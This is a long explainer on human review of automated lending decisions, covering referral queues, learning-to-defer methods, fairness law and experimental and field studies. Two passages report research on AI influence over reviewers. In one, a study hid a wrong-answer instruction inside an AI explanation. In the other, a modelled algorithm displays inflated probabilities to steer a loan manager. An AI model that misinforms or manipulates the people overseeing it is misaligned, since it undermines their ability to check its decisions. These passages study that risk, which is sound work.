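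Files also wait longer when review times vary. If nine files in ten take five minutes and the tenth takes two hours, the average is 16.5 minutes, but the wait is more than five times as long as it would be if every file took 16.5 minutes. Review times may vary in a similar way in a referral queue that mixes payslip checks with self-employed applicants' accounts.

Once utilisation reaches 100 percent, the queue never reaches a stable length. Suppose the invented lender adopts the wide band and requires 20 minutes per file. Its reviewers finish 840 of the 2,000 referrals each week, so the backlog grows by 1,160. After three weeks, 3,480 files are waiting, and a new one will wait about 29 days. In the United States, the lender will soon start missing the 30-day limit for notifying applicants.

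The lender can hire more reviewers, narrow the band of cases it refers to them, or tell them to finish each file in 8.4 minutes. Hiring takes months. Narrowing the band means letting the engine decide cases that the lender had not trusted it to decide. Faster review needs no extra budget and clears the queue at once, but reviewers miss more errors, and the lender doesn't see the ones they miss.

Reviewers may speed up without being told. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, a reviewer glances at a case and forms an estimate, *π*, of the probability that it is wrong. Each further minute of checking removes part of the remaining risk at a rate *κ*, which is 1/15 in the lending example. A missed error costs *K*. A minute of review costs *θ*, which includes the delay to everyone else in the queue. Checking is worthwhile only if

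*π* > *θ* / (*κK*).

If a missed error costs $600 and a reviewer's minute costs $1, a case is worth checking only when its chance of error is above a threshold of 2.5 percent. If a backlog raises the cost of a minute to $4, the threshold rises to 10 percent. The added cases in the wide band, with an error rate of 4 percent, would then get a proper check in a quiet week but not in a busy one. Bartolucci and Vivo calculated an example in which risky cases became more common and filled the queue. This raised the threshold from about 11 percent to about 33 percent, so reviewers let more moderately risky work through unchecked.

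This kind of rubber-stamping can happen without automation bias, because it is a sensible use of scarce time given the harms the reviewer considers. But the reviewer may overlook much of the harm. A wrong approval costs the lender money, while much of the harm from a wrong decline falls on the applicant. A reviewer who counts only the lender's losses would therefore leave too many recommended declines unchecked.

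### Letting a model choose the cases

A lender whose reviewers can read 500 files should send them the 500 where their review will help most. A score band is a crude way to find those files. Computer scientists have worked on this problem since at least 1970. *When AI Should Not Decide* (2026) begins its short history of the field with Chow's work on rejection from that year. A classifier with a reject option makes a prediction when its confidence is high and otherwise abstains. *AUC-based Selective Classification* (2022) lists credit scoring as one of its uses.

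Abstaining when the model is unsure takes no account of whether a person would do any better. Learning to defer adds an estimate of that. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, set out the usual objective, which is to minimise the expected number of errors:

*L* = E[ **1**(*r*(*x*) = 0) **1**(*h*(*x*) ≠ *y*) + Σⱼ **1**(*r*(*x*) = *j*) **1**(*m*ⱼ(*x*) ≠ *y*) ].

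For an application *x* with right answer *y*, the model would output *h*(*x*) and reviewer *j* would answer *m*ⱼ(*x*). The rule *r*(*x*) determines who decides, with 0 standing for the model. Each **1**( ) equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise, so the formula counts an error only when the chosen decision-maker is wrong. The best rule gives each application to the decision-maker most likely to be right.

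Learning to defer can refer different cases than a score band would. Suppose the engine is 55 percent likely to be right about one applicant and a reviewer is 60 percent likely, while for a second applicant the figures are 75 and 95 percent. If there is time to review only one file, a lender that refers the most uncertain case picks the first applicant and raises the chance of a correct decision by 5 percentage points. A lender that uses learning to defer picks the second and raises it by 20.

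Without a limit on workload, the rule can produce absurd assignments. As *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) observes, a fraud analyst who was better than everyone else would receive every case, when that analyst should ideally see only the hardest ones. Alves and colleagues therefore assign a whole batch at once. They choose the assignments *A* that maximise

Σᵢ Σₐ P(correct | *x*ᵢ, *a*) *A*ᵢₐ,

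where *A*ᵢₐ is 1 if option *a* (an automatic answer or a particular reviewer) decides case *i*, and 0 otherwise. Each case gets exactly one decision-maker, and no reviewer *j* gets more than a set number of cases, *H*ⱼ.

They tested this on a public dataset of one million synthetic bank-account applications, modelled on real ones, of which 1.1 percent were fraudulent. An alert model flagged suspicious applications, and the method divided these among a classifier and nine simulated analysts. In the scenario with the lower alert rate and the standard costs assigned to errors, rejecting every alert produced a cost of 4.79 per 100 cases, compared with 4.58 for the classifier alone, 4.0 for random assignment among the classifier and analysts, 3.63 for an earlier deferral method, and 3.4 for the new method. The new method reduced the cost by an average of 8.4 percent across the six scenarios, but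 in one of them it did no better than random assignment.

These results show that choosing cases well can matter about as much as having reviewers at all. They aren't evidence that reviewers help, because Alves and colleagues simulated only analysts whose decisions would cost less, on average, than rejecting every alert. The simulation also kept the analysts' accuracy the same however many cases they received, which removes the trade-off in the lending example.

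Simpler methods can also keep reviewers' workload within a limit. *FiFAR* (2023), which presents a fraud dataset for this research, describes a baseline that ranks a batch by score and declines the top 5 percent. It then assigns the next cases to analysts until they reach capacity, and accepts the rest. The number of available reviewers determines how wide a range of scores goes to review each day. A lender could do this without modelling its staff, and it would at least keep reviewers from having less time per file in busy weeks.

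Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, go further by considering how many posts are already waiting for review when deciding which to refer. Social platforms commonly use two fixed thresholds, as Dana's bank does with 640 and 700, and send posts that score between them to human reviewers. Lykouris and Weng object that fixed thresholds ignore the queue, and they argue that borderline cases are not always the best ones to refer.

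Two invented applicants illustrate their second objection. One is equally likely to earn the lender $50 or lose it $50. The expected profit is zero, so the applicant is exactly borderline, but a perfect reviewer would save the lender only $25 on average. The other has an 80 percent chance of earning the lender $800 and a 20 percent chance of losing it $2,500. The engine approves this applicant because the expected profit is $140, but a perfect reviewer would save the lender $500 on average. Lykouris and Weng's rule refers a case if the expected loss from the better automatic decision outweighs the delay that another case would add to the queue.

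More recent work extends this to systems that are still learning how reliable they are. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, add up penalties for wrong answers, expert reviews and waiting. Their best policy refers an answer if its probability of being right is below a threshold that depends on the current backlog. The system finds out whether an answer was right only if it refers the question, so the algorithm refers more at first to learn. Lenders similarly don't find out whether applicants who were automatically declined would have repaid, which is a reason to refer some cases that the calculation alone would not. But a reviewer's opinion doesn't reveal whether they would have repaid either.

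Both queueing papers assume that the human answer is always correct. That may be reasonable for the mathematics questions in Saketos and colleagues' experiments, but a lender needs to know how often its reviewers are right. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) lets accuracy change with the number of cases a person has handled, rising slightly during a warm-up and then falling. On one set of images, the simulated reviewers peaked at between 80 and 100 percent accuracy and declined towards 40 to 50 percent. The method kept the number of referrals within upper and lower limits and outperformed earlier methods on all four image datasets. However, the fatigue curves came from psychology, not from measurements of reviewers at work. Fatigue from handling many cases is also different from having too little time for each.

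### Uncertain cases and people with sparse data

Referring the most uncertain cases can also mean referring some groups of people much more often than others. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument about UK law, with consumer credit as one of two case studies.

Models have less data on people with short or patchy credit histories, so their predictions about them tend to be less certain. Suppose 8,000 of the invented lender's applicants have long histories and 2,000 have short ones. The narrow band might refer 320 people with long histories, or 4 percent, and 180 people with short ones, or 9 percent. Applicants with short histories would be 20 percent of all applicants but 36 percent of referrals. If race or sex is linked to having a short history, referral rates will differ between those groups too.

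Sargeant and colleagues compare two ways to handle uncertain predictions. Selective abstention hides the prediction, and the reviewer decides without it. Selective friction shows the prediction with a yellow flag to say that the model is unsure. Both start when the prediction's entropy passes a threshold. For an estimated repayment probability *p*, entropy is

*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*),

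which is highest when *p* is 50 percent. A threshold of 0.9 would select everyone with a repayment probability between about 32 and 68 percent.

Their main objection to abstention is that applicants with sparse data wait longer and depend more on which loan officer they get, while those with plentiful data get quick, consistent decisions with the model's help. Under the Equality Act 2010, a neutral rule can be unlawful indirect discrimination if it puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. The lender can defend the rule as a proportionate means to a legitimate aim, such as reducing errors. It would then have to explain why it did not use a less harmful alternative, such as recalibrating the model, setting different thresholds for different groups, or using friction.

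Sargeant and colleagues prefer friction on legal grounds because it keeps the prediction available and puts everyone through the same process. They are much less sure that it improves decisions. A reviewer might ignore the flag or, most troubling in their view, treat it as a reason to decline someone the model would have approved. They also doubt that reviewers will often correct the model when it wrongly scores an applicant as high-risk. They cite research by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang in which most overrides were no better than random or favoured already advantaged people. Sargeant and colleagues describe this as evidence on lenders, but the research was about bail judges, so it is weaker support for a claim about credit.

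Referral can also benefit applicants. An applicant with a short credit history may have payslips and rent receipts that the engine never saw but a reviewer can read. Without the referral, the engine might decline the application. Whether referral helps these applicants depends on the detection and wrongful override rates for their group, which may differ from the overall rates. In the wide band, where reviewers do more harm than good, groups that are referred more often would probably bear more of the harm.

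The case for friction is also weaker at a lender that automates most decisions. Sargeant and colleagues compare the two methods in a process where a person decides every application, but Dana's bank uses software to decide clear cases. Adding a yellow flag to Dana's score would let the reviewer work with the score, but Dana would still wait for a person while an applicant who scored 720 got an immediate answer.

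Entropy is also a questionable referral trigger in lending. It suits a lender that approves anyone more likely than not to repay. Most lenders decline at a much lower risk of default, so an applicant with a 50 percent chance of defaulting is an easy decline even though entropy is at its maximum. The difficult cases are near the lender's cut-off.

Technical work suggests other ways to choose whom to refer. Lykouris and Weng's rule would refer a person when review is likely to prevent a costly error, not just because the model is uncertain. That could reduce pointless referrals of people with sparse data, or increase referrals if reviewers help most with their files. *A Burden Shared is a Burden Halved* (2021) builds a fairness adjustment into a rule that sorts mortgage applicants into low risk, high risk and "indecision". A lender that used such an adjustment to equalise error rates among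 its automatic decisions might have to refer even more people from the group whose outcomes the model predicts badly.

A lender can also ask for more evidence. *When AI Should Not Decide* argues that low confidence is not the only reason to withhold a decision in a job interview, because an incomplete answer may support neither a good nor a bad judgment. A thin credit file often presents the same problem. Requesting six months of bank statements addresses the missing data directly and leaves less to the reviewer's discretion, but it adds to the burden on the applicant.

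The way a lender displays a prediction also affects the reviewer's decision. Xu and Dean (2023), in *Decision-aid or Controller?*, model a loan manager who treats an 80 percent chance of repayment as if it were 67 percent. An algorithm that had learned the manager's habit could display 94 percent instead, and the manager would act as if the chance were 80. The decision would improve, but only because the lender had misinformed the person meant to challenge the software.

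An honest yellow flag avoids that problem, but reviewers need time to consider it. Sargeant and colleagues warn that reviewers under time pressure may misread flags, and that warnings become less effective if they appear too often. A reviewer with 8.4 minutes for each of 2,000 flagged files can give little extra attention to any of them.

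## Controlled experiments on lending decisions

A lender cannot easily measure how many errors its reviewers catch. It never learns whether a declined applicant would have repaid, and it rarely hides the software's score from half its reviewers for comparison. In an experiment, researchers can know the right answer for every applicant and randomly choose which reviewers see the software's advice, so they can tell whether the advice caused a difference.

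Ben Green and Yiling Chen ran some of the first controlled experiments on lending decisions. *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019) describes how people recruited online made predictions about loans and criminal defendants with help from an algorithm's risk score. Green and Chen tested participants against three principles, quoted in *Trustworthy Human Computation* (2022): people should predict more accurately with the algorithm than without it, judge its accuracy and their own well enough to know when to rely on it, and use it without racial or gender bias. Participants generally became more accurate with the algorithm's help, but they could not judge how accurate it was, did not rely on it less when it performed badly, and showed bias in how they used it.

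A lender already has the software, so it needs to know whether a reviewer and the software together are more accurate than the software alone, not just more accurate than unaided people.

### The Joint Research Centre experiment

Green and Chen's participants were not loan officers. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) describes a later experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany. The Commission wanted to know whether fair advice from an AI system makes people's decisions less discriminatory, and whether biased advice makes them more so. Of the participants, 705 made lending decisions and 706 made hiring decisions.

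The applicants were also real people: 528 members of the public in the two countries, who completed two tasks in February 2023. In the lending task, they learned that a loan of 100 points would grow to 300, and they decided how many of the 300 to give back to the lender. On average, they chose to return 108. In the hiring task, they added up sets of four numbers for five minutes and got 61 sums right on average. They earned a bonus only if a professional later picked them.

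The researchers used these results to train a "generic" and a "fair" AI for each sector. All four models used an applicant's age, education, income and interview score, which came from a short questionnaire about motivation and confidence. The generic models also used gender and nationality, and they graded men and Germans higher. Removing those two inputs lowered the lending model's measured accuracy from 91.7 to 84.5 percent.

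About a third of the professionals decided alone, a third had the generic AI and a third had the fair one. They first said which characteristics mattered to them and which type of applicant they preferred. They then chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. In most pairs, the applicants differed in gender or nationality. Professionals with an AI saw its grade for each characteristic and an overall grade, on a five-step scale from "--" to "++". The researchers told them whether the AI took gender and nationality into account and that they were free to ignore the grades. The researchers also warned those with the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

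Lenders earned whatever one of their chosen applicants returned, an average of €4.40. Because all the applicants had already decided how much to return, the researchers also knew what the rejected ones would have paid back. But returning points in a game tests honesty or generosity, and is weak evidence of whether a borrower could keep up payments after losing a job.

### Earnings, gender and nationality

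The AI's advice was worth following, but access to it did not improve the professionals' choices.

| Average result per applicant | Lending (points returned) | Hiring (correct sums) |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen without AI | 109.1 | 59.1 |
| Chosen with the generic AI | 109.8 | 59.9 |
| Chosen with the fair AI | 107.2 | 59.9 |
| Recommended by the generic AI | 119.8 | 64.8 |
| Recommended by the fair AI | 114.9 | 61.2 |

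Professionals who decided alone did no better than chance. Those with the generic lending AI scored about ten points less per loan than if they had always followed it. The real gap may be smaller, because the researchers trained the models on the same 528 people whom the professionals then judged, and a model usually does worse on people it has not seen.

To measure discrimination, Gaudeul and colleagues estimated how each difference between two applicants changed the chance of choosing the first one. In simplified form, the regression is

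P(first applicant chosen) = 0.5 + *b*₁*G* + *b*₂*N* + other differences.

*G* is 1 if the first applicant is a woman and the second a man, −1 if it is the other way round, and 0 if they have the same gender. *N* does the same for Italians and Germans. The other differences between the applicants include their education, age, income, interview score and how closely each resembles the professional.

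Without AI, *b*₁ was 0.042, so the professionals chose a woman over a comparable man about 54 percent of the time. The nationality coefficients imply that German professionals chose an Italian over a comparable German about 44 percent of the time, and Italian professionals did so about 51 percent of the time. Together, the variables explained only 3 percent of the variation in choices, so the professionals did not apply any of these preferences consistently.

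These figures combine lending and hiring, where the results differed. Lending professionals showed no significant preference by gender, nationality or age when they decided alone, and they put more weight on income. The overall preference for women therefore came mainly from hiring, where the professionals gave income no weight. These results did not match the preferences stated beforehand, when human resources staff on average said they preferred men and bankers said they preferred women.

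Gaudeul and colleagues present the effects of the AIs in charts and do not estimate them separately for lending and hiring. With the generic AI, the professionals became less likely to choose Italians. The change was larger among Italian professionals, who had shown no bias against Italians when deciding on their own. The fair AI ignored nationality, but the professionals could still see it on the screen, and German professionals still preferred Germans.

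The fair AI removed the preference for women. The generic AI also moved choices towards men, but the team's accounts differ on how far. One part of the report says discrimination against men fell, while the summary says a bias against women appeared. Both descriptions would fit a shift that ended close to equality. The shift was clearest among male professionals, who went from favouring women to favouring men.

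The researchers also tested whether a fair AI could make a prejudiced person discriminate more effectively. Suppose a manager will hire a woman only if she scores at least two points higher than the male candidate. If her true score is 7 and his is 6, a manager who learns these scores from an accurate AI hires the man. Without the AI, the manager might misjudge the scores as 8 and 5 and hire the woman. The researchers found no sign of this effect. The professionals' stated preferences influenced their choices about equally with and without an AI.

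### Equally willing to follow, mostly unwilling

The team has summarised these results in two ways that seem to conflict. EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision-making* (2024), an early account by the Commission unit that ran the study, says that overseers "largely ignored AI advice". EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) says that overseers were just as likely to follow an AI programmed to be fair as one that was not, and concludes that human oversight is not enough to prevent discrimination.

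Both statements are true. Even when the AI graded one applicant two steps above the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time, and this was so for both AIs. Someone who ignored the grades and tossed a coin would have chosen the same applicant 50 percent of the time. If a share *s* of decisions followed the AI and the rest were coin tosses, then

*s* + (1 − *s*)/2 = 0.55,

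which makes *s* 10 percent. On this simple model, the professionals ignored the advice in nine decisions out of ten. Half of the decisions that followed it would have gone the same way anyway, so the advice changed about one decision in 20.

A small effect can still lead to discrimination if it always favors the same group. Suppose professionals make 1,000 decisions, each between an Italian and a German applicant, and would otherwise give 500 loans to each group. If the AI always grades the German two steps higher, the Italians would get 450 loans instead of 500.

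The professionals were clearly not rubber-stamping, or they would have followed the AI nearly every time. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a 2024 conference paper by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues on the same experiment, calls the professionals' behaviour algorithm aversion. This means rejecting software's advice even when following it would give better results.

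But this was not real challenge either. Researchers in this field have a similar standard called appropriate reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), citing earlier work, defines it as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly.

A rough calculation suggests that the professionals' disagreements were no better than chance. The average applicant returned 108 points. If the generic lending AI's picks returned 120, the applicants it passed over would have returned about 96. Someone who followed the AI in 55 percent of pairs, without any idea of when it was right, would have earned

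0.55 × 120 + 0.45 × 96 = 109 points.

The professionals earned 110 points. With the fair AI, the same method predicts 109 points, and they earned 107. The calculation is approximate because the 55 percent applies to the strongest recommendations and the researchers did not pair applicants at random. Still, a bank manager who saw reviewers depart from 45 percent of recommendations would probably conclude, wrongly in this case, that they were checking the system closely.

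The experiment may also make rubber-stamping look rarer than it is in practice. The professionals had to click on one of two applicants, so disagreeing with the AI took no more effort than agreeing. A bank underwriter who overrides a recommendation may have to write down a reason or get a manager's approval.

### What the professionals said afterwards

Gaudeul and colleagues then interviewed 13 of the professionals for an hour each, and seven of them also joined group workshops. The interviewees were volunteers. Four of them worked in banking according to one of the report's two tables, and nine according to the other. Their comments can suggest explanations for the results but can't show how common each one is.

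Several interviewees put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. One German banker asked whether the decision should take the applicant's perspective or the bank's, and added, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people." Others would accept a discriminatory recommendation if it matched company strategy. Telling such reviewers to oversee the AI would not make much difference unless their employer also told them that preventing discrimination was part of the job.

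The models could take combinations of characteristics into account, but the professionals interviewed believed that the AI simply added up separate points for age, income and so on. They thought people were better than software at judging how an applicant's characteristics fit together. The on-screen explanation that came with every recommendation had misled some of them by showing a separate plus or minus for each characteristic.

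Participants also wanted to know how their decisions turned out. During the experiment, the professionals had no results to learn from. Participants from finance suggested comparing past recommendations with later results, and said that seeing the AI proved right would make them trust it more. Others asked for clearer guidance on when to override it.

The professionals' accounts of how they used the AI were unreliable. Those who said they had relied on it were no more likely to have followed it. Those given the generic AI rated it as fair as the others rated the fair AI, even though the researchers had told them about the difference. This is another reason to be careful with surveys in which organisations report on their own checking.

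### Explanations and confidence scores

Other researchers have tested whether presenting the AI's advice better would help people use it well. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, asked 288 people online to accept or reject eight loan requests each. Some had no AI, some saw its prediction without an explanation, and others saw the prediction with one of four kinds of explanation: similar cases, the weight of each characteristic, the rule behind the prediction, or a counterfactual (a change to the application that would have reversed the result).

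Showing the weight of each characteristic, as the Joint Research Centre did, made people no more accurate than the other forms of AI help. Counterfactuals improved accuracy, mainly by leading people to follow the AI more when it was right, although participants found them harder to understand. In a bank, this would mean fewer wrongful overrides, but not necessarily a higher detection rate.

People also followed the AI more, and with less mental effort, when it reported high confidence. This partly supports the idea of putting a yellow flag on uncertain predictions, because reviewers are likely to think harder about a case when the system shows low confidence. It also means they are more likely to accept a wrong prediction shown with 95 percent confidence. A mistyped income can produce such an error, because nothing in the model's input shows that the number is wrong.

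*Is That Clear?* (2026) summarises earlier research in which explanations made people more likely to accept both correct and incorrect recommendations. An explanation can accurately describe how the engine reached its answer without helping the reviewer see that the answer is wrong, as when the stated reason is a high debt ratio that includes a loan the applicant has already paid off.

### Recording a judgment before showing the advice

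A lender can also ask reviewers to commit to a decision before they see the engine's. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, summarise earlier tests of this method. Green and Chen found that it improved the combined performance of people and the algorithm. In other experiments, people who decided first were less likely to agree with the AI, and the method reduced over-reliance more than explanations did. Participants liked it less, so a lender that chose its review screen by staff preference might reject the more effective one.

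Spillner and colleagues' own experiment shows a weakness of the method. They asked people online to predict which university students would drop out. Each participant judged 15 students, making a first choice for each and then a final choice after seeing the AI's suggestion. Among the 283 participants analysed, accuracy rose from 65.5 percent to 72.3 percent after they saw the advice. The AI was right in 11 of the 15 cases, or 73 percent, so the participants improved but did no better than the software alone.

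The researchers had also hidden an instruction in one explanation, telling participants to choose the wrong answer. Of the participants shown that explanation, 87 percent missed the instruction. The AI had agreed with everyone's first choice in that case, so they had little reason to keep reading. When the AI agreed with them, people across the experiment spent about 46 percent less time on their final choice and almost never changed their minds.

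Deciding before seeing the AI's answer makes reviewers look again mainly when they disagree with it, so this method will not catch an error that both make. If a clerk has mistyped the applicant's income, both may decline the application, and the AI's answer then appears to confirm the reviewer's. The method therefore works better if the reviewer checks the payslip before making the first judgment.

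### Advice from a language model

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) used the same two-step method with 306 people who judged whether loan applicants were creditworthy. Participants read 11 facts about each applicant, recorded a decision and then saw the AI's prediction. Some could explore explanations on a dashboard, while others asked a chatbot questions such as which factors mattered most or what small change would reverse the prediction. A large language model ran the chatbot for some of the second group.

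The chatbot somewhat improved people's understanding of the AI and their trust in it. But people relied on the AI too much with both the dashboard and the chatbot, and the language model made this worse. He and colleagues suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people think they understand something better than they do. Recording a decision first did not prevent over-reliance. Since everyone in the experiment did this, the results cannot show whether it reduced over-reliance.

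A fluent explanation can also come from a system that is less accurate than the one it is explaining. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), researchers used a language model, GPT-4, to analyse another model's predictions about people's incomes and about reoffending. On its own, GPT-4 was right about income only 59 percent of the time, less often than the model it was analysing. Newer language models would probably do much better, but they would also write more convincing defences of a wrong recommendation.

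The wording of the advice may help. *Is That Clear?* cites research in which people relied less on a language model's answers when the model expressed uncertainty in the first person, and were better at rejecting wrong answers when it gave sources. In lending, the source could be the payslip. A link that opens it next to the income field would give the reviewer something to check, unlike a paragraph about the applicant's finances.

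### Time limits, rare errors and accountability

None of these loan experiments varied how much time participants had, so they can't confirm the link between time and detection in the earlier calculations. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) comes closer to the conditions of a busy review team, although it concerns court cases. Participants had up to ten minutes for each of 12 cases to check whether it met a set of legal requirements. If time ran out, the website marked any unfinished requirement as satisfied. Similarly, if a lender's system confirms the engine's recommendation when a review is late, its log will record agreement where nobody had finished checking. Participants with and without AI had the same time limit, so this study can't show what a shorter one would do either.

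Experiments also need far more errors than most lenders would tolerate. Each participant in Cau and Spano's experiment judged eight of an engine's decisions. If the engine had been right 97 percent of the time, a participant would have had a 78 percent chance of seeing no errors. Spillner and colleagues found that even simple models predicted student dropout with more than 95 percent accuracy, so they limited theirs to 73 percent.

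That is closer to the error rate in the earlier example's narrow referral band than to the much lower rate among the cases the wide band added. Reviewers who find an error every few files have a reason to keep looking, but those who have confirmed 60 sound recommendations in a row may check the next one less carefully. Experiments with eight to 15 decisions can't show how quickly their attention fades.

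Sam, the underwriter with 140 files a day, would finish the Joint Research Centre's 12 decisions in a little over half an hour. Over several months, a reviewer could come to trust a good engine too much, or could learn where it tends to fail. An average over one short session would miss both changes. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) includes a separate question in its scheme for classifying experiments, on whether researchers took explicit steps to measure how an algorithm's effect changes as the same person makes more decisions with it.

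Professional accountability is also hard to recreate in an experiment. The Joint Research Centre's participants were anonymous, and a lender who chose badly lost a few euros. In a bank, an underwriter who approves an applicant against the engine's recommendation may have to explain the default to a manager, while one who followed the engine can point to its recommendation. Real reviewers are therefore probably more likely than the professionals in the experiment to agree with the engine, especially when it recommends a decline, because nobody will ask them about a loan the bank never made.

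## Field comparisons of models, loan officers and the two together

In field studies, loan officers with managers and targets decide on real applications, and their borrowers can default. But researchers lose some control, and they may have to estimate what the software would have earned by itself.

Some of these studies compare software with people who work separately from it. They can show which cases people handle badly, but they don't test review directly. Others look at what happens when a person can change the software's output, which is closer to what a lender that refers some applications to staff needs to know.

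### Car loans assigned at random

Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025), in *Rise of the Machines*, studied a large American car lender that introduced automated underwriting in 2013 and kept its human underwriters. The lender randomly assigned each application to one or the other with equal probability. It received some 2 million applications from about 4,000 dealerships, and about 140,000 of them became loans. The share was low partly because a dealer or customer can take a competing lender's offer.

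In the study's appendix, Jansen and colleagues describe human underwriters who used written guidelines to sort borrowers into risk tiers, each with its own interest rate. The machine was fairly simple. It put the borrower's risk factors into an equation whose weights came from a regression on default.

The machine's loans earned 10.2 percent more profit than human-underwritten loans and had a 6.8 percent lower default rate, both in relative terms. In slides from 2021, Jansen and colleagues put the profit on human-underwritten loans at 26.4 percent of the amount invested and the machine's at 2.7 percentage points more. The default rate was roughly 23.5 percent for human-underwritten loans and 1.6 points lower for the machine's, so this lender served much riskier borrowers than a typical bank. The machine also charged 0.44 points more interest, which accounts for part of the extra profit.

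Most of the loans had not reached the end of their terms, so the researchers had to predict some of the later payments and defaults. These predictions probably do not explain the machine's advantage in profit, which was 2.5 points among the 18,887 loans whose full terms fell within the study period, almost the same as in the whole sample.

People and the machine performed similarly on simple, low-risk loans, but people did worse on risky and complex ones. Jansen and colleagues measured a loan's complexity by the likely error in predicting default from the recorded facts about the borrower, the loan and the car. In the 2021 analysis, the machine's profit advantage was 4.2 points for borrowers with both a low credit score and high debts relative to income, and 1.8 points for all other borrowers.

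Besides difficulty, a second reason was the human underwriters' incentive to win deals, which the machine did not have. For high-risk borrowers, the lender required an exception and a higher interest rate on loans above 125 percent of the car's value. An underwriter who wanted to win the deal could offer a competitive rate just below that line. Human underwriters made a disproportionate number of loans there, and these performed badly. After 36 months, the machine's loans just below the line had a default rate 8 percentage points lower than the human ones.

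Indarte, an economist at Wharton who discussed an early version of the study, asked for more detail on how the lender had randomised the applications. She suggested checking whether the two groups matched on things that should not affect underwriting, such as the day of the week. The later appendix does not make clear how the randomisation worked, but the machine still has a 2.4-point advantage in an analysis there that adjusts for the day of the week and the day of the month. Indarte also asked whether algorithms would do worse where soft information matters more, as in small-business lending.

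### When the complex cases are the ones referred

Lenders usually automate decisions on simple applications and give the complex ones to people. Jansen and colleagues found that people performed as well as the machine on simple loans but worse on complex ones, which suggests that this division may be backwards.

Both the engine and reviewers make more mistakes on complex applications, so reviewing these cases can add more errors than it removes. In an invented example, the engine is wrong about five of 100 simple applications. Reviewers correct four of those errors and reverse one right recommendation, for a net gain of three. The engine is wrong about 20 of 100 complex applications, and reviewers correct six of those errors but reverse eight right recommendations. This lender would do better to leave the complex cases to the engine. A lender that sets its referral band by the engine's error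 rate alone would miss this possibility.

The underwriters in the experiment never saw the machine's answer, so the study can't show how well they would have reviewed it. They also had an incentive to win deals, so the results may not apply to reviewers at other lenders who don't have that incentive.

A loan counted as complex in this study if the recorded data made default hard to predict. Dana's score of 668 fits that description quite well, but a payslip that contradicts the income field is a different kind of difficulty, because a person can resolve it by finding out which figure is right.

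### A slider for adjusting the machine's credit limit

Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, tested what happens when lenders get more freedom to depart from a machine's recommendation. The 428 lenders were suppliers that offered trade credit, meaning they gave business customers time to pay for goods. They subscribed to Credit2B, a company that uses a neural network to predict late payment and recommends a credit limit for each customer. The average supplier had more than 7,000 customers, so it could hardly assess each one from scratch.

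On 30 November 2018, Credit2B gave a random half of the suppliers a slider next to the recommended limit. They could move it up or down to reflect their "expertise and private information". The other half continued to see a single number. Neither group knew about the experiment. To estimate the slider's effect, Costello and colleagues calculated

effect = (after − before, with slider) − (after − before, without slider).

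Subtracting the second change removes anything that affected both groups, such as a bad month for the economy.

The slider increased suppliers' departures from the recommended limits by 18 percent relative to the other group. They raised some limits and lowered others, and the increases were larger on average. Overall, suppliers with the slider ended up with customers who paid better and had better credit scores afterwards. But the improvement in credit risk came only from private firms with neither public financial statements nor social media accounts. The extra discretion made no detectable difference for listed companies or for private firms with social media accounts.

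The model had little data on the opaque firms, while a supplier might have visited the premises or seen the next quarter's orders. These firms were therefore hard for a different reason than the hardest cases in the car-loan experiment, where people did worst, so the two results may not conflict. In a survey, one supplier told the researchers that rapport with certain clients made it more comfortable with them than the score suggested.

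Suppliers also used the slider for other purposes. When several suppliers competed for a customer, those with the slider took on worse credit risks than those without it, but their sales orders later grew more. A lender that looked only at defaults would count these overrides as mistakes, even though the supplier may have knowingly accepted a riskier customer to sell more goods.

The experiment covered only about three months with the slider. Part of the measured benefit was an improvement in later credit scores, which are weaker evidence than actual payments because they are predictions. Suppliers without the slider could still depart from the recommendations to some extent, so the experiment compared more discretion with less and doesn't show how the machine would have done without people. Costello sat on the company's advisory board.

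### Showing loan officers the algorithm's reasons

A supplier with a slider knows what the machine recommends but not why. In *The Power of Disagreement*, Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025) ran a field experiment on microloans to test whether seeing the reasons helps. They were concerned that people might either become "human borgs" or reject algorithms altogether.

The researchers varied whether loan evaluators could see the main factors behind the algorithm's recommendation. Lu described the results in an ASU News interview, *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*. The algorithm was already very accurate, so following it was usually sensible. Showing evaluators these factors did not make them disagree with it much more often, but it made them better at choosing when to disagree. Evaluators and the algorithm together did better than either alone.

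The improvement came from a small number of cases. Evaluators tended to override the algorithm when its reasons seemed inconsistent with each other or with the case, which Lu called "self-contradiction". For example, an algorithm might recommend a decline while giving weight to several facts that usually count in the applicant's favour. An evaluator who sees only the word "decline" cannot notice this. When evaluators disagreed too much, their decisions got worse.

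Most of the benefit went to applicants whom the algorithm would have wrongly rejected. Evaluators approved some of them without approving significantly more borrowers who later defaulted. Wrongful rejections usually go undetected, so it matters that review reduced them here.

Lu gave no error rates in the interview, so the size of the gain is unclear. A hypothetical example shows how much selectivity can matter even when the number of overrides stays the same. Of 1,000 recommendations, 50 are wrong, and evaluators override 60 in both conditions.

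| | Reasons hidden | Reasons shown |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 60 | 60 |
| Errors corrected | 20 | 40 |
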